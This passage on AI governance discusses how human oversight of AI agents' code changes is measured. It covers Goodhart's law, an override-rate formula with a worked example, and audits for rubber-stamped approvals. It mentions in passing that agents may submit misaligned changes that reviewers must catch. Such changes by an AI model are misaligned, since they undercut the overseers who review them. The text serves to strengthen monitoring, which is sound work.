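Mitchell and colleagues note that attempts to monitor overseers' behaviour are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value when it becomes a target. An engineer judged on such measures can leave a window open to increase her recorded reading time, or run trivial tests to increase her test count.

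The override rate, the share of changes that engineers refuse or alter, is a particularly poor target:

**override rate = share faulty × detection rate + share sound × false alarm rate**

If 0.1% of changes are misaligned and the false alarm rate is 10%, doubling the share of misaligned changes that engineers detect from 40% to 80% raises the override rate only from 10.03% to 10.07%. An engineer with a target of 12% could reach it by rejecting more good changes over their formatting. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases.

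*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Requiring reasons for both would remove the extra effort of refusing, but an engineer could paste in the agent's own summary as her reason for approving. Auditors should therefore check whether her reason adds anything to what the agent supplied. The same work recommends that overriding the AI should not harm a person's career. An engineer who fears for her promotion has good reason to make the log show a better review than she carried out, which is another argument for showing managers only team results.
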